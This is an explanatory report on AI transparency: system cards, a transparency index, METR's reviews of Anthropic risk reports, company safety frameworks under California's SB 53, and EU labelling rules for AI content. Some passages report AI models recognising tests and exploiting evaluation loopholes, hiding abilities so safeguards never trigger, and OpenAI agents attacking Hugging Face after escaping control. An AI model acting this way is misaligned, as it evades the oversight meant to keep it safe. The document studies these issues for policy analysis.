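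| Microsoft | Transparency Notes for its Copilot products | Data used, safety limits, ways the product can fail |
| Google | Model cards for Gemini and Gemma, and separate safety documents | Model information, policies and evaluations |

Mitchell and colleagues designed the original model card to help readers decide whether a model suited a particular job, and none of its nine sections covers the decision to release the model. The system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are largely about whether the company was right to release its model. This change makes some sense for general-purpose models, because nobody can list every group and use in advance. But a hospital that wants to know how well a model works for its older patients may learn little from a test of whether the model could help build a weapon.

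Companies have also decided whether and when to publish these documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Early users of either model had to rely on the company's launch announcement.

### From test results to a decision

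The argument that connects the test results to the decision is the hardest part of a system card to standardise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a periodic document separate from its system cards, makes this argument for several models at once. It breaks the case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the one that fails. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others deal with the harm that known and unknown misalignment could cause.

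Anthropic lists several ways the argument could be wrong. One is that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could then behave well in every reported test but badly after release, so a card can mislead readers about the risk even if it reports the results accurately.

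### How the companies score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to compare what AI companies disclose. Its researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from where it got its training data to how people use its models. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. They averaged about 41 points, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024.

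| Group in 2025 | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps they took to reduce those risks.

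The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to meet, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but stopped in 2025.

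OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the longest system cards, yet both were in the index's middle group. The index gives points for disclosure on subjects the industry reveals little about, such as training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. Companies scored better for disclosing test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model with a high score could solve the problems or had memorized the answers.

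Companies that had signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The Code was only a few months old, so the difference may have arisen because companies that were already more open were more willing to sign it.

In 2024 the index's researchers asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and each made new information public on about 17 indicators on average. No law required this, so the request and the prospect of a public score seem to have been enough to persuade them.

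### What outside testers can see and print

Some companies let outsiders test a model or review the company's argument. This should make a card more credible, but how much depends on what the outsiders see and who controls the text. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, worked with Anthropic on several reviews, under terms that varied between reviews.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
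|---|---|---|
| Section of the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Review of the risk report's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Review of the risk report's section on automated research, and a wider assessment, November | The internal report and extensive private data | Could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

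METR (2026) worked on the Mythos 5.1 card without pay and called its assessment preliminary. It ran a few tests of its own but based its judgement mainly on information from Anthropic. A reader who sees an outside tester's name in a system card might assume the tester measured everything independently.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and that they changed none of their conclusions, though they made small changes after its comments. Still, a company with a veto could in principle allow only favourable reviews to be published, and readers would never know about the others. The November terms were better in this respect because METR could at least tell readers that something was missing.

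Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

### Disclosures that hurt the company

Some of these reports include facts that are hard for a company to admit, which symbolic documents tend to leave out. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic reported that the outside tester Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

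The August 2026 risk report produced worse headlines, including The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which was based on one of the report's disclosures. The article also reported Anthropic's statement that its models may give significant help to people who want to develop weapons, and that its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements in the models. Anthropic would have left these disclosures out if it had wanted only to reassure the public.

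The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical about the value of such reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this had been a mistake, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz found almost all of the report's 186 pages meaningfully new, unlike the copied sections on Hugging Face. This verdict assumes, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, that Anthropic did not silently omit the worst of what it knew.

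### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Outsiders can rarely check for such omissions, but METR could do so for the August risk report because it read both the public and private versions.

One subject was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, capabilities could advance faster than outsiders can assess them. Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

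METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. That is less than two, so the public statement was not false on this measure. But "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5.

The difference affected a safety decision as well as the wording. Anthropic has a threshold for accelerated research, meant to give early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

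Anthropic's system cards also gave figures, some of which Mowshowitz (2026) compares with METR's results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Document | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| August risk report, private version | Just under 2 times, plausibly more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
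| A Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's benchmark analysis, November | About 1.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 times |

These figures cover different dates and do not all measure the same thing, so the higher numbers in November don't prove that the earlier ones were wrong. "At least 1.5" is also compatible with 2. More importantly, a reader could not have worked out the later estimate from the cards. According to Mowshowitz, the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from including recent internal models, which outsiders could not test.

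METR's own number is uncertain. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, the company said, the details could help other developers go faster.

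That is a serious reason, and here it is also a safety reason, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would make the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the need for secrecy does not justify the August sentence very well, because Anthropic could have written "close to 2, and possibly more" without revealing anything about its methods.

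### The public card and the confidential report

Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice describe many of the same tests in their system cards and in their confidential Model Reports to the AI Office. The Code specifies what those reports must contain, but a company decides what to put in a system card unless another law applies.

A company could save a lot of work by using the same test results and much of the same argument in its public card and its report to the AI Office. Outsiders see only the public card, so they can't tell how much companies do this. Reuse would be harmless if the company wrote the full analysis first and then cut it for the public. It would be worse if staff started with the public card, which lawyers and publicists usually have reason to soften, and sent it to the AI Office with a few appendices.

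The AI Office can compare a company's Model Report with its system card, as METR did with the two versions of the risk report, and look for places where the public wording is more confident than the confidential wording. It could then ask the company to explain the difference without having to run its own tests.

### Evaluation Cards and the problem of ageing forms

Even when companies publish test results, readers often can't compare them, because two companies may run the same benchmark with different questions, settings or numbers of attempts. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format that records which part of a benchmark a score comes from, who ran the test and under what settings. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

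The team designed the format after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing people who run or use evaluations. It then built a tool that fills in the cards from existing databases, because developers have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. The tool covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, and shows how little context companies usually provide.

- For 96.5% of the results, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing.
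- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

When a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third party had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to reproduce it, while the developer had filled in none. Some of these details may be in system cards that the databases do not capture, so the figures are better evidence of what readers can easily find than of what companies have written down.

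People often object that AI changes too quickly for any fixed form, and the history of these documents partly supports them. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their card with a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments, and their questions about intended use fit a general-purpose chatbot poorly. The transparency index had to replace many of its indicators after two years, which made its scores harder to compare over time. Anthropic's clearest tests stopped showing progress. If a rule had required every company to report those tests, the companies would soon have reported nearly identical top scores.

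Questions about how a test was run stay relevant longer than lists of tests. Readers need to know who ran the test, on which version of the model, with which safeguards switched off and with how many attempts, just as much for an agent that works for days as they did for a chatbot in 2023. A regulator could keep those questions constant and let the tests change.

Reuel and colleagues made every field in the Evaluation Card optional so that a partly completed card would still be useful. Most cards on Hugging Face omit limitations because their fields are optional too. But an Evaluation Card marks the missing fields, so a customer choosing between two models can see which developer left them blank.

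## Company safety frameworks that became legal documents

Safety frameworks are AI companies' own policies for managing severe risks. Like model cards, they began as a voluntary practice, whereas most of the documents described so far began with a law. Companies started writing them in 2023, and lawmakers in the United States and the EU later based legal duties on them.

### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

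Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In all three, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises to add stronger safeguards if a model has it.

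At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set out in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The promise was voluntary and there was no penalty for breaking it, but Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

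### What California required

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. In the law's opening findings, legislators credited the major developers with already making safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but found some companies' reporting inconsistent or insufficient.

The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and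 manages the risks of using its models internally.

The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

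A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, so a campaign group that finds a breach can do little more than publicise it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, far below the AI Act's limit.

Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". But a California Assembly analysis points out that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company can therefore comply by choosing weak rules and following them.

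Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another amendment took assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures, so companies now send summaries to the state in confidence. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

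Other states soon followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Her office said the act would require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law covering safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU Code of Practice also requires its signatories to have a framework, and specifies the contents in more detail.

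### The legal risk of a precise promise

Companies that can be penalized for breaking their own safety frameworks have a reason to word them carefully. Suppose Company A promises that independent experts will test every new model for ten working days before release, while Company B writes only that it may seek outside advice where appropriate. Both then release a model after three days of outside testing. Company A could face a penalty for breaking its framework, but Company B has complied with its own and would have done so even without any outside testing.

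A cautious lawyer would advise a company to copy another company's wording. In Edelman's account, managers and lawyers reduced their employers' legal risk by interpreting a vague statute. Under SB 53, a company's lawyers can go further and write the rule their client must follow.

Several things work against this incentive. The penalty is small for a company of this size, and a detailed framework can reassure customers, staff and investors. The company must cover all ten subjects, so it can't avoid risk by leaving one out. In Europe, a signatory to the Code must define measurable risk tiers. But a broken promise can cost more than the SB 53 penalty if someone cites it in a different lawsuit.

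### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how precise these promises are. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

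The study groups the criteria into four dimensions. The last column of the table shows the score a company would get by adopting the best practice among the 12 frameworks for each criterion.

| Dimension | What the company should set out | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How it looks for known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and how it measures that | 17% | 39% |
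| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods that banks and nuclear operators have used for decades. Some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check whether it kept its word. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. They described risks as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions an outsider could verify. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and the median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

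These percentages depend heavily on the criteria. Three of the six researchers also helped write the risk management proposal behind the criteria, which sets a demanding standard for a practice that was only about two years old. The team scored published documents, so a company with careful staff but a short framework would score poorly. But each score comes with quotations from the framework and an explanation, so readers can check it.

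For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leaders in AI capability. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that a company with less advanced models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon. This fits the idea that companies word their promises more cautiously when those promises might have consequences. The scores don't show that SB 53 made the companies' wording vague, because the companies wrote these versions before the law took effect.

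### A promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause is a good example of how a commitment can change over time, because it dates from the first framework and the company changed it after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic later described its 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

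Under an exception in the version of Anthropic's safety framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created much the same risk, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In early 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3 of its safety framework, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. In a long published explanation, Anthropic mainly argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

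The commitment became harder to test. Under the old policy, an outsider could compare the capabilities Anthropic reported with its safeguards, and object if it went ahead without the required ones. Without a promise to stop, the same facts would no longer show a breach. This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid liability, since it openly cited competition, which is a plausible reason. It has also published the risk reports that METR reviewed, which give outsiders more evidence about its models than a promise alone would.

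Other companies had loosened the wording of their safety frameworks before any US law could penalise a company for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues traced these changes between versions of the frameworks published in 2025.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with historical rates |
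| Google DeepMind: the argument that a model is safe | The company will update it through further testing and threat analysis | The company may update it if monitoring makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: tests of safeguards | A commitment to testing by outsiders | Outsiders may receive unredacted documents |

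The first change shows why a numerical threshold is useful. An evaluator can estimate whether research speed has doubled, as METR tried to do at Anthropic, but can't show that a company has crossed a threshold described as "substantial".

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. SB 53 should help because it now requires companies to explain material changes publicly. But the explanation doesn't have to be convincing, and a company can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version.

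### Two accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation of a breach about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

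OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the report it released with the model. Under that reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested this model could not, though it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

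If OpenAI is right, unclear wording protected it from a claim that a clearer promise would have supported. The Midas Project's account implies that OpenAI reinterpreted the rule just as it began to matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The second accusation concerned a more precise promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company committed to assigning every new model a tier from one to three in each category. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least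 three violations of the law that year.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document showed how its practices matched specific legal requirements. It had published assessments of these models under the older framework, and it rated Astra's cyber capability "critical", the highest level.

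That answer suggests that OpenAI now has one framework for running its safety work and another for satisfying regulators. The newer document's headings combine the EU's term "systemic risk" with SB 53's "critical safety incident". If staff make their decisions under the older Preparedness Framework, the legal document could become a formality, like the privacy forms Waldman studied. The difference also affects safety work, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

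OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. But SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, and anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. If OpenAI had promised only to consider the risk of losing control, the Midas Project could not have pointed to a missing tier.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this is part of a wider pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its examples can't show how often companies keep their commitments.

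### The attack that SB 53 missed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an example of the loss of control that frameworks are supposed to prevent. But SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Before passing the bill, legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury.

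In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation the same month. At the end of September, his office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. California's unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

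Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations by withholding details of other incidents.

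These claims are still unproven, but part of the case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. A company's promises can therefore be used against it even where SB 53 doesn't apply. This strengthens enforcement but also gives lawyers another reason to keep the promises vague.

### Whether frameworks reduce risk

A company can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. Its safeguards usually apply only if a test shows that the model has crossed a threshold, so a model that recognises the test and hides its abilities may never trigger them. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called global risk management frameworks "still immature" and pointed to significant gaps in the evidence.

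Some evidence suggests that companies act on their tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. This is how an if-then promise should work. But it's hard to know whether the companies would have done the same without a published framework, and nobody can observe the attacks the safeguards may have prevented.

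### The case for enforcing companies' own rules

When legislators began work on these laws, companies knew far more than legislators about testing advanced models. A detailed statute could have required tests that were out of date before it took effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on these grounds. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting either company.

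This approach lets the law follow changes in practice without an amendment. If a company adds a threshold for AI that automates research to its framework, that promise becomes binding. The law also requires companies to describe how they incorporate industry best practices, so one company's improvement can put pressure on the others. In Stelling and colleagues' study, a company that adopted all the best existing practices would score three times the median, which suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying each other.

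Publication also lets outsiders help with enforcement. The Midas Project made its second accusation without a subpoena, by comparing OpenAI's framework with the company's system cards. The group could have embarrassed a company that broke the Seoul commitments in the same way, but no state could have sought a penalty.

The approach is weakest when a company promises very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a low floor because a company only has to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. Ziosi lists how detailed frameworks must be as one of the choices California still has to make. If the state accepts only frameworks with thresholds that an outsider can test, a vague framework could itself break the law, and companies would gain less by avoiding precise promises.

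## Labels and notices on AI-generated content

Article 50 is the part of the AI Act most like the cookie rule, because ordinary people see the results on their screens. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers chatbots, AI-made pictures, cloned voices and some written text. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 is meant to reduce deception, impersonation, fraud and manipulation, and to help people make informed decisions about what they see and hear.

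### Four duties

The Act splits the work between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | It is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Standard editing help; changes that don't substantially alter the original |
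| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits | None beyond policing |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Lighter rule for art and satire; text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

All four paragraphs also exempt systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Only the marking duty came with extra time, giving generative systems on the market before August until 2 December to comply.

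Providers can choose how to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, as long as the notice is clear and comes no later than the first exchange. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a general statement that a website uses AI. The Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually do, but expects reminders in riskier cases, such as AI companions or financial advice. It also warns against "banner blindness", when people see a notice so often that they start to ignore it.

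### What needs a label

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic face that belongs to nobody can count. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake. An advert that uses AI to make a product look better than it is would be a deepfake, but an advert showing a real car in front of AI-made scenery normally wouldn't.

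The exception for text is harder to police. A newspaper can publish an AI-written summary of a council meeting without a label if an editor has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission says the review must at least include fact-checking. Neither a spell-check nor simply having an editorial policy counts. But a reader who sees no label can't tell how long an editor spent on the article. A publisher could easily write a good review policy and then ignore it, much as Edelman's employers did with their grievance procedures.

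The biggest gap concerns private individuals. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a flooded town, then posts it on social media for purely personal reasons. The generator's provider must put an invisible mark in the picture. The person who posts it doesn't have to label it, because the AI Act exempts purely personal use. The platform doesn't have to label it either, because a company that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act doesn't require it. People who see the picture may therefore get no warning that it is AI-generated, even though everyone involved has obeyed Article 50.

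The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure they might take.

### The code and its "AI" icon

As with the code for model providers, independent experts wrote a voluntary code to turn these duties into practical steps. Six of them led the drafting from September 2025, with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board have since judged it adequate.

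The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires providers to mark content in two layers. The first is metadata, information attached to the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is a watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can detect but people can't perceive. The layers are complementary because metadata is easy to read but disappears when someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark can survive the screenshot but needs a special detector.

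Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Watermarks are less reliable in text, so a provider may limit its detector for them to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. Other detectors must generally be free, and open to the public wherever the content is public, though smaller providers can charge for heavy use.

The code describes a metadata technology without naming one. IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the press, concludes that only C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, fits the description. IPTC's analysis, reprinted in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), points out that no existing technology meets all four of the Act's tests for marking: effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Fact-checkers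 currently have to upload a picture to each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable pointer in the file to the right detector.

The main requirement for deployers is a visible label with the capital letters "AI". The EU offers a free icon in three variants, but companies can design their own. People must be able to notice the label without clicking. In a video, it must appear at the start and again after any interruption, such as an advertising break. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer or, if its meaning has been explained enough to the public, a recognisable sound.

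### What firms can still decide

Bontcheva and colleagues write that compliance with the labelling duty "is not a check-box exercise". They specify the form of the marks and labels fairly closely but leave much of the substance to the companies.

| Subject | Required of signatories | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of detection | Measure it and show low error rates | What counts as low, and the benchmark until recognised ones exist |
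| Damage to the mark | Test against cropping, compression, screenshots and deliberate attacks | Which attacks are plausible |
| Appearance of the label | The letters "AI", readable and recognisable | Size, colour and style |
| What AI did | Nothing more than "AI" on a visual label | Whether to add "generated" or "modified", and which part changed |
| Metadata on the signatory's own platform | Nothing | Whether to preserve it |

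The fourth row could matter most to viewers. The same two-letter label can appear on a video of a real speech with one altered sentence and on a video of a speech that never took place. The last row matters for Google and Meta, which signed as providers of AI systems but also run some of the world's largest platforms.

Signatories must give authorities their compliance documents in response to a reasoned request, but outsiders won't necessarily see the test results. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, had listed public reporting among the parts of the second draft that needed strengthening.

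The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines, which cover the legal questions, on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. It put off formal adoption until the translations were ready, and by 5 November it had posted translations on the page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, but they make the code hard for companies to ignore. A company that hasn't signed the code should explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is the same as the one for model providers, but it is lower for smaller companies.

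### Who signed

More than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the code for model providers. Midjourney, xAI and TikTok were not on the list. The deployers range from Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania to small advertising agencies and Greek news sites. The group is broad, but the people most likely to spread a harmful deepfake would not sign such a code.

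### What labels do to people

Experiments suggest that people notice and believe AI labels, but the labels don't always change what people think of the content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

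Labels had more effect on news headlines. In two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. People were sceptical largely because they assumed AI had done all the work without supervision, which is a good argument for making the "generated" or "modified" part of the EU label compulsory.

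The difference between the two results makes some sense, because readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it but have to trust the source of a headline. The first result isn't necessarily a failure of the law, either. If people know that an AI wrote an argument and still find it convincing, nobody has deceived them about its source.

Deepfake videos are a harder case for labels, because the viewer has seen something that didn't happen. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

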